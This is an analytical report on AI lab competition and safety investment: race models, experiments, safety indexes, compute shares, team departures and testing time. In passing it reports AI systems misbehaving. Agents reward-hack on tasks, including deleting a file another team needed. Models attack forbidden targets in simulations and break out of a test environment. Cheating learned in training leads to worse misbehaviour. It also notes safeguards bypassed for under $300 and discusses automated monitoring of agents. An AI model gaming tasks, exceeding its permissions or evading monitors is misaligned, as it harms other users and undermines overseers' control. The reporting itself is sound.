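The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model and the labs in Gan's count a catastrophe only as the loss of their own future profits, but real developers may care about more than that. A developer who also counted the deaths of eight billion people would be more careful than these models predict, while one who expected AGI to save millions of lives a year might be less careful. Laboratory experiments can test how people choose when they are ahead or behind, though not with stakes this high.

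## Whether motives or position in the race decide how careful a developer is

In most models of a race, every lab has the same aims, so a lab's caution depends on its position: how far ahead it is, how many rivals it has and what it would lose by waiting. *The Compendium*, by contrast, blames the race on the ideologies of individuals. If the models are right, replacing a lab's leaders would do little to make it more careful.

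Many experts believe competition is dangerous whoever is competing. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. "Competitive dynamics", in which developers or states rush out unsafe AI to gain an advantage, tied for the highest severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance of it causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths, at 16.6% without new precautions and at 10% or less with pragmatic ones. These figures are expert estimates and don't measure how labs behave.

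### What each motive changes in the calculation

A motive affects safety by changing how a developer weighs its options. It could change how big the prize seems, how bad a rival's win seems, how likely catastrophe seems, what share of the losses the developer counts, or how impatient it is. The matches below between motives and these factors are an interpretation, because nobody has measured them.

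| Motive | What it changes | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Utopian | The prize is larger and delay costs lives, but a catastrophe would also destroy more | More safety research, less willingness to wait |
| Accelerationist | Catastrophe seems unlikely, and waiting seems not to prevent it | Less caution |
| Successionist | Losing control to AI may not count as a loss | Less caution |
| Commercial | Only the company's own losses count, and bills make delay expensive | Less caution, unless customers or courts punish harm |
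| Strategic | A rival's win seems much worse | Less caution in a close race |

In the earlier example of two labs racing for $100 billion, a lab that skipped its safety tests had a 90% chance of beating one that ran them, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it won. Both skipped the tests because each counted only its own losses. Now suppose one founder also counts the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Testing becomes the better choice once that harm exceeds these amounts:

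| Founder's other beliefs | If the rival tests | If the rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | $122 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| A rival's safe win is as bad as losing $100 billion | $344 billion | $3.1 trillion |
| The chance of catastrophe is 1%, not 20% | $4.3 trillion | $39.5 trillion |

A careless rival raises the first threshold about twelvefold. The founder's tests cut the chance of catastrophe from 18% to zero if the rival also tests, but only from 20% to 18% if it doesn't. Concern for other people therefore has the most effect when one lab's choice can still change the overall danger. In Tan's model, that concern makes no difference because the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway.

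Even the largest amount in the table is less than $5,000 per living person. A founder who expected a catastrophe to kill everyone, and put any ordinary value on human life, would test in all six cases. Lab leaders who publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still hurry presumably think their own delay would barely reduce the danger, or that a rival's victory would be nearly as bad.

### A paid race between two players

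Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. Pairs of strangers played two companies competing to develop a technology, under these rules:

- In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps.
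- If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.
- The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2. Tied players split the prize.
- A winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group.

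Under these rules, a player could gain a lot by taking a little risk. In a nine-round game between two players who always chose Safe, each would earn 59 points. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the race and earn 99 points on average, even in the 90% group. Choosing Unsafe every time would earn only 12 points. A player who was behind had good reason to speed up, because losers never suffered setbacks.

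From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer play at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They had also expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six coin-toss gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

They then looked for other patterns. The table gives the changes in the odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe):

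| What happened earlier | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent chose Unsafe in the last round | 2.4 times as high | Strong in this analysis |
| The player chose Unsafe in the first round | 1.3 times as high | Moderate; weaker after allowing for later events |
| The player was one step further ahead, and both had just chosen Safe | 26% lower | Borderline |

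An opponent's Unsafe choice would raise a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 70%. But the effect was weaker in the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which allows for lasting differences between pairs. In that analysis, after a player had chosen Safe, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe by only 1.3, and the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

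The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In a simpler analysis that averaged over all situations, players who were further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Players got ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the effect of their position is hard to separate from the effect of their habits.

The experiment also didn't test motives. A taste for risk is different from a wish to cure diseases or a fear that a rival will win, and all the participants played for small sums of money. Every pair competed under the same rules, so the results can't show how much more safely people would have played without a rival.

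The tendency to copy a rival is the finding most likely to apply to companies, since it also appears in many other experiments with repeated games. Copying can help or harm safety. In a computer model that Fernández Domingos and Han built to explain their results, the most successful strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent when the risk level was 90%, but to start with Unsafe and then copy when it was 60%.

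Other parts of the game are less realistic. A lab's decision about testing may involve a board, lawyers and hundreds of engineers over several months. An AI catastrophe could also hurt the losers, so a lab that is behind has a reason for caution that the players didn't have.

### Scientists racing to publish

The stakes are higher for scientists whose careers depend on being first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. It uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on objective measures of quality, such as how much detail the data capture.

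Hill and Stein estimated each project's potential by using facts available at its start to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were 60% more likely than those at the 10th to be in a race with another team. Scientists finished the high-potential projects more than two months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move an average structure into roughly the bottom quarter.

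Hill and Stein tested whether important structures are lower in quality simply because they are harder to solve. They looked at structural-genomics groups, which receive US federal money to solve a wide variety of structures and care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures appear in journals, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. If difficulty explained the lower quality, quality should have fallen equally in both groups as a project's potential rose, but it fell less steeply in the structural-genomics groups. In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who thought it was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

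This is good evidence that rewards for being first can make skilled professionals less careful. It is weaker evidence that motives don't matter, because scientists choose where they work, and those who care less about winning may prefer structural genomics.

Beliefs about the race may matter too. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work. Yet the 877 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed greatly overestimated both the chance of losing and the harm it does, according to iSchools, an association of university information schools. If AI developers make the same mistake, some of their haste comes from misjudging their position, which better information could correct.

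Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, usually by running a new experiment for about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. A lab that released a dangerous AI system too early might not be able to correct the mistake.

### Labs in the same race

If competition alone determined caution, labs selling similar products to the same customers should take similar care. But the Future of Life Institute, which also funded some of Han's research, found large differences in its latest AI Safety Index. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June 2026:

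| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Founders' stated motives predict these grades poorly. Anthropic's founders and Elon Musk both said they wanted to offer a safer alternative to existing labs, yet Anthropic ranked first and xAI seventh. The institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Either the founders' real motives differed from their public statements, or similar motives led to very different companies.

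All the labs have low grades for existential safety, which covers plans to prevent human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened earlier promises to pause, some citing competitors. Competition may therefore make every lab less careful while leaving large differences between them.

Companies get credit on the index for disclosure and also for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The endorsement indicator partly measures attitudes, so the index is not well suited to testing whether attitudes lead to safer conduct.

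Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which developers call "reward hacking". Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

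The December 2026 results for 20 models included:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

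InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, while open-weight models (which anyone can download) from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. It also cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

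Google's three models cover almost the whole range. They come from one company with one set of leaders, so neither the leaders' motives nor the company's place in the race can easily explain the gap between them. Gemini 3.8 Flash is from an older generation, and Google uses the name "Flash" for its faster, cheaper models. That gap may come from training methods, the amount of testing or the size of the model.

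A low cheating rate also doesn't make a model safe in other ways. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an earlier version of Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises and reported that it attacked forbidden targets more often than older OpenAI models did (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

### What else differs between the labs

The labs differ in several ways besides their leaders' motives, and nine companies are too few to separate the effects:

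- **Size.** A large company can employ people to write safety policies and answer surveys, which would raise its grade even if its models were no safer.
- **Wealth.** Money makes caution more affordable, but it doesn't guarantee it. Google is far richer than Anthropic and scored lower. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested how much it would cost to get around four models' safeguards against helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300.
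- **Lead.** The three companies with the highest grades also make the strongest public models. They may be more careful because they are ahead, or they may simply attract more scrutiny.
- **Product.** A company that sells AI agents to businesses has a commercial reason to stop them from cheating. A company that publishes its models' weights has less control over safeguards, because users can remove them.

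Comparing companies in similar positions, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, removes some of these differences. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a more safety-minded lab, but Anthropic scores only 0.38 points higher in the index, and its models cheat slightly more often than OpenAI's in Gray Swan's test. If motives mattered most, the two companies should differ more. Five years of competing for the same customers and researchers may have made them more alike.

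Meta and xAI are better evidence that differences inside companies matter. Both trail the leaders and are run by a very rich founder. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 indexes, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Both founders stayed in charge throughout, so a fixed motive can't explain the movement any better than competition can. Part of the gap may reflect disclosure, since Meta answered the institute's survey and xAI didn't.

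Following one lab over several years would be more informative. If it cut safety work whenever a rival caught up, even though its leaders stayed the same, that would suggest its position in the race was the cause. A new chief executive's motives would be the more likely explanation if safety spending changed after they took over while the lab's rivals and finances stayed much the same.

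## What labs did with safety budgets, teams and testing time

OpenAI has left the fullest record of how a lab's safety work changed as its rivals caught up. Sam Altman has run the company throughout, except for five days in 2023. That year, OpenAI made a promise specific enough for outsiders to check.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the project 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years.

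The team lasted ten months. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that OpenAI never kept the promise and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. According to OODA Loop, the leaders often refused even a fraction of the promised amount. A later New Yorker investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share of computing power at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

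The promise was loosely worded. One person familiar with the team said OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year, Quartz reported. It also covered only the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, and the company kept adding more. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, the promise would have been worth these shares of the growing total:

| What OpenAI meant | July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2027 |
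|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 compute every year | 20% | 10% | 1.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 compute every year | 5% | 2.5% | 0.3% |

Even if OpenAI had fully kept its promise, safety's share would have become very small by 2027. But the reported 1–2% is too low to meet the promise, on either reading of it, for the ten months the team existed.

When he resigned, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint suggests commercial pressure, since chips used by his team couldn't also serve ChatGPT's customers or train the next model. It doesn't prove that the race was to blame, because a company with no rivals would also have had customers to serve.

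Internal politics may explain why this team in particular lost out. Goldman (2024) recounts that Sutskever had joined the board members who dismissed Altman in November 2023, and that he seemed to disappear after Altman returned. That left the team in a poor position to ask Altman for scarce chips. OpenAI then folded the team's work into broader research. Its leaders may have believed that safety researchers do more good alongside the people building the models. That would be a reason to close the team, but not to refuse it the chips it had been promised.

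### How much compute safety gets now

The best recent figure is still Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety research from 13 to 20 July 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Anthropic calls this estimate conservative because it excludes work that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as the compute that runs safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content). Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so its share of compute doesn't measure its share of effort.

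News outlets disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the research that AI systems carry out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of research compute that those AI systems use for all purposes. Only under the first reading would safety have a share above 6%.

One week is also a short period to judge by. If safety research uses 6 of a lab's 100 chips and the lab adds 50 more to train a large model, safety's share falls to 4%, though nobody has cut safety research. Anthropic calls its measurements a prototype. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. Compute suits this kind of checking because it is among the most verifiable inputs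 to AI research, according to a passage quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

A small share of a lab's compute can still be worth a lot of money. The research group Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute. If safety also got 6% of research compute that year, that would have been worth about $250 million, or about 2.5% of Anthropic's total spending.

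If safety's share of research compute stays at 6%, the amount spent on it will grow greatly. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, according to an article about its October filing for a stock market listing (Forlini, 2026). If half of that went to research, safety would get about $17 billion and other research would get about $266 billion.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists ten main takeaways from the company's filing, none of which is a figure for safety spending. He reads the filing as playing down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He says the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Companies write such filings to attract investors and avoid lawsuits, so the wording is weak evidence about the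 safety budget. It is better evidence that Anthropic thinks investors worry more about the company falling behind than about safety.

Safety's share of a lab's compute can depend heavily on what counts as safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a made-up example of a lab's accounts in which 64% of all compute goes to capability research, 19% to customers, 4% to safeguard classifiers and 4% to other research, including safety. Most of the rest is idle. Research outside capabilities gets about 6% of the lab's research compute, similar to safety's share at Anthropic. Counting the classifiers as safety would raise the safety total from at most 4% of all compute to at most 8%.

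After its models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI introduced a system to monitor its riskiest work. OpenAI says the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers and that it won't pass this on to customers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The figure happens to match the 2023 promise, but it applies only to the monitored work. If the system covered a quarter of OpenAI's compute, it would add 5% to the company's total.

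OpenAI accepted that cost and partly paused training for two weeks while competition was intense, so competition doesn't always prevent spending on safety. But OpenAI spent the money after an accident that had embarrassed it and harmed another business, and monitoring also protects OpenAI from its own models.

Labs give much smaller sums to outside researchers. OpenAI granted $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund set up by the UK's AI Security Institute, and said the grant helped make the fund one of the largest funding efforts for independent alignment research. The grant is about 3% of the $250 million estimated above for safety compute at Anthropic. OpenAI argues, correctly, that labs are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute. As a result, the people best placed to find a problem with a model often work for the company selling it.

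### Teams and departures

Labs have closed some safety teams and founded others:

| Date | Lab | Change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Founded the superalignment team |
| February 2024 | Google DeepMind | Founded an organisation for AI safety and alignment |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Closed the superalignment team |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | Closed a team that advised on readiness for AGI |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Closed its mission alignment team |

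A lab can close a safety team without reducing the number of people doing its work. If ten safety researchers move into product teams, the headcount stays the same, but they now report to managers who have launch dates to meet, which may matter most when a researcher asks for more time.

OpenAI lost many of its safety staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, estimated that gradual departures had reduced the staff working on AGI safety from about 30 to 16 by August. Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left after Sutskever and Leike, including the co-founder John Schulman.

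Leike, Kokotajlo and Schulman gave different reasons for leaving OpenAI. Leike said he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities. Kokotajlo had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AGI approached. Schulman wanted to concentrate on alignment but said that OpenAI's leaders had supported such work. Leike's and Schulman's departures weakened OpenAI's safety work, but both stayed in the field by moving to Anthropic. In this case competition helped safety researchers, because a rival lab wanted to hire them.

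The New Yorker later asked to speak to OpenAI researchers working on existential safety. A company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The remark suggests that the subject had lost standing inside OpenAI, but one representative's answer is weak evidence of what its researchers do, and the company still employs people to study alignment.

Google DeepMind's AGI safety team grew while Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT. In August 2024, its researchers wrote that the team had expanded by 39% the year before and by 37% so far that year. A lab can therefore race and hire safety researchers at the same time, but these figures don't show whether the team grew faster than the rest of the company or faster than the risks it works on.

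At xAI, where the Future of Life Institute found no sign of a meaningful safety team, beliefs about safety may matter more than competition. A former employee told The Verge in February 2026 that safety was "a dead org" there and that Elon Musk equated it with censorship. If that account is right, xAI might neglect safety even without rivals. But it comes from one anonymous source, and xAI was further behind than the leading labs, so competition may also have played a part.

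Anthropic has lost safety researchers too. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team working on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Jacob Coxon's resignation that September is the clearest case of someone leaving because of the race. By then Anthropic was preparing to go public. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

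Resignations are better evidence of what individuals will tolerate than of how much a lab invests in safety. Evan Hubinger shared Coxon's fears but stayed. People who leave may feel free to say what their colleagues also think, but they may also be the ones who disagreed most. Those who stay often own shares in the company, which gives them a reason to judge it more favorably.

### From six months of testing to a few days

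In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it gave people to test new models for danger. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in March 2023, but only days with its o3 model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Eight people familiar with the testing told the newspaper that it had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources, as *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester who thought OpenAI should have been growing more cautious as its models improved.

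This case is the most direct evidence that competition reduced safety investment. The sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. The timing also fits, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, before ChatGPT set off the commercial race, and had several strong rivals by 2025.

OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient. That is partly convincing, because software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but an automated test finds only what its designers thought to look for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities became apparent only after two months of testing, so a few days of automated tests might have missed them.

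The comparison also exaggerates the fall somewhat. OpenAI spent the six months before GPT-4's release training the model to behave better as well as looking for dangers. GPT-4 was also a large step beyond its predecessor, whereas labs now release smaller updates several times a year and testers can reuse what they learned from the last one. That justifies a shorter test for each update, provided that someone also checks the cumulative change, because ten small updates can add up to a model that would have had months of testing if it had been released all at once.

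Testing time hasn't fallen steadily since then. OpenAI delayed Astra over its hacking ability, which shows that a lab may still wait when it expects a particular danger, even in a close race. This willingness to wait helps less with unexpected dangers, which are the ones a long test is most likely to reveal.

The time between training and release also matters less than it did, because labs now use their best models themselves before selling them, or without ever selling them. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers one such model under the name "Model 2". According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, and Anthropic intends it only for internal use. A model can also do damage inside a lab, as an OpenAI model did when it broke out of a test environment. For models like these, the review before a lab's own staff start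 to use them matters more than the number of weeks before a launch. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the company does this review.

### Late and missing safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a report on the model about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report about six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Google defended its delay by describing the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental, but the public could already use it.

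A lab that publishes its report late may still have tested the model before release, as Google said it had with Gemini. But late results are less useful, because outside experts can't point out gaps in the testing until people are already using the model.

Competition is a plausible cause of the late safety reports, but probably not the only one. Labs wanted to launch quickly, and waiting for a finished report would have delayed them by days or weeks. But writing one takes few people and almost no compute, so a lab that cared about it could usually have had it ready. Secrecy and indifference explain the delays about as well. Labs could also delay without penalty. Google and xAI had promised governments in 2024 that they would be open about safety, but City AM noted in 2025 that neither the UK nor the US had a binding rule. Since January 2026, a California law has required large frontier developers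 to publish a safety report when they release a new frontier model.

### Labs that gave something up

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool, and offered them up to $100 million worth of free use. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over its small, weakly defended test network.

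Anthropic gave up whatever revenue it would have earned by selling Mythos Preview widely. Its revenue still more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, but nobody knows how much faster it would have grown with the model on sale.

Concern about attacks is the simplest explanation for Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from customers, but several other things made the decision easier. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals in this ability, so it risked less by waiting. Chips were scarce, and a very large model is expensive to run for millions of customers. The announcement also advertised how capable Anthropic's models had become. The company could also keep using Mythos Preview in its own research, so withholding it from customers did little to slow the race towards AGI. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with sometimes doing good things "at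 substantial cost" and judges its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

Moonshot AI went further in one respect, by making the model itself less capable. The Chinese lab removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking, and Moonshot had given up only about a sixth of the possible improvement.

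Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so it can't withdraw a published model or watch how people use it, and users can remove safeguards added at the end of training. This gives it a reason to act earlier in training, by leaving out dangerous knowledge. Users could train that knowledge back in, but they would need data, skill and chips.

Giving up the ability to attack networks doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot's position. A month after Moonshot published the weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Few customers choose a general assistant for that ability, so Moonshot had little to lose by removing it. Removing a skill that customers value, such as writing software, would be a harder test of how much a lab will sacrifice.

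### How safe the models are

In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed what Anthropic had achieved with the chips, staff and testing time it put into safety. Anthropic's August risk report had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed, mainly because they judged that the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

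The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

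If models are safe mainly because they aren't very capable, capability research will eventually make them unsafe. That could happen quickly, judging by Anthropic's own figures. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the work entirely on its own.

Anthropic relies heavily on software to supervise its AI agents. In August 2026, the agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read the 50 or so most urgent. Some automation is unavoidable because no company could hire enough people to read everything, but safety then depends on how well the software chooses those 50. This makes METR's doubts about the monitoring more worrying than a shortage of human reviewers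 would be.

Anthropic is careful about some risks. It now acts as though its models can significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons, and it gave one risk a more cautious rating than its own arguments seemed to require, according to a report on the brokerage site Webull. It also disclosed several faults in its safety systems. Outsiders can criticise Anthropic in detail partly because it publishes more than most labs do. But it has loosened a pledge that Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described as a commitment to stop building models it couldn't control.

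In November, METR published two further assessments after Anthropic gave it much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Competition limited what METR could tell the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The reason may be a good one, because publishing a lab's best methods could help its rivals. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, but other experts can't check how it reached them. METR says much of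 the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

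## Whether safety pays: the argument for a race to the top

Dario Amodei thinks competition can spread good safety practices as well as erode them. He calls this a "race to the top", in which labs copy or outdo one another's safety work. It is Anthropic's main justification for building a technology that its founders fear. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes several ways in which a careful lab can influence the others:

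- **Published techniques:** other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes.
- **Recruits:** when people join Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.
- **Customers and the press:** they sometimes exert similar pressure.
- **Public analysis of risks:** outsiders can oversee the industry better if labs share what they know.

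Amodei says the race-to-the-top theory doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI, though he admits there is "a real tension". A leading lab can do more to get its rivals to raise their safety standards, but its lead also speeds up the whole field.

In the earlier example, the entry of a careful newcomer with a one-in-four chance of winning made every lab hurry and raised the overall risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point. Its entry would instead make the world safer if its example also led each rival to cut its own risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Modest imitation is therefore enough if the newcomer adds little haste, but much more is needed if it adds a lot.

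The evidence about recruits comes from Amodei's own experience, and he has an interest in the conclusion. The claim is still plausible because labs compete for a small number of researchers, and several who cared about safety left OpenAI for Anthropic. Researchers' influence may shrink as AI systems do more of the research.

### Who gains from safety work

How much safety work a lab can profitably do depends on who benefits from it:

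- **Product safety** improves what the lab sells. In training on human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the lab adjusts the model to give answers they would rate highly. This makes a chatbot less harmful and also more useful.
- **Self-protection** spares the lab from theft, lawsuits and scandal. It includes securing the model's weights and filtering out requests from criminals.
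- **Public protection** mostly benefits people who are neither the lab's owners nor its customers. Research on preventing AI from escaping human control is the main example.

Suppose a lab is considering one project of each kind. Each would cost $10 million and do $100 million worth of good, divided as follows:

| Project | Benefit to the lab | Benefit to others | Lab's gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
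| Product safety | $60 million | $40 million | $50 million |
| Self-protection | $30 million | $70 million | $20 million |
| Public protection | $2 million | $98 million | −$8 million |

Every project is worth far more than it costs, but a lab that cared only about profit would turn down public protection. That decision could change if the project also attracted a scientist worth $9 million to the lab, because the lab would then come out $1 million ahead.

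This advantage fades if the race to the top succeeds, because a scientist has no special reason to choose Anthropic once every lab does the same work. Anthropic seems to accept that. One goal in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is to make safety a universal practice backed by law, and its president, Daniela Amodei, writes that building AI safely isn't "a competitive differentiator". A month earlier, her brother Dario had written that he wanted AI companies to compete on safety. The two aims are compatible if competition is a temporary way to reach a standard that everyone then has to follow.

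A lab's motives can also lead it to fund work that the market won't. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic had studied the inner workings of AI models from the start and published all of that research, although it had no commercial value for about four years and was just beginning to acquire some. Research meant to protect the public sometimes becomes useful for product safety in this way, but a lab can't count on that when it decides what to fund.

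Amodei gave another example that fits the theory less well. Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by about six months, partly because it didn't want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, which started a race. Few people outside Anthropic could have known about the delay at the time, so it put no pressure on rivals to wait.

### Customers, courts and insurers

Customers can reward safety only if they can judge it, and Askell and colleagues doubt that most buyers of AI can. Anthropic's sales show that a relatively careful lab can succeed, but its customers may simply have wanted a model that writes good software. Better evidence would come from customers who chose the safer of two equally capable models, or paid extra for it. OpenAI decided not to charge customers for its new monitoring, perhaps because it thinks they wouldn't pay, or because it thinks it should bear the cost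 of fixing its own failures.

Customers also have little reason to pay for other people's safety. Askell and colleagues mention Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles with a possible brake fault that could have injured pedestrians as well as drivers. Drivers want working brakes for their own sake, so pedestrians benefit. But a company that buys a coding assistant gains much less from a filter that stops a stranger from using the same model to design a virus.

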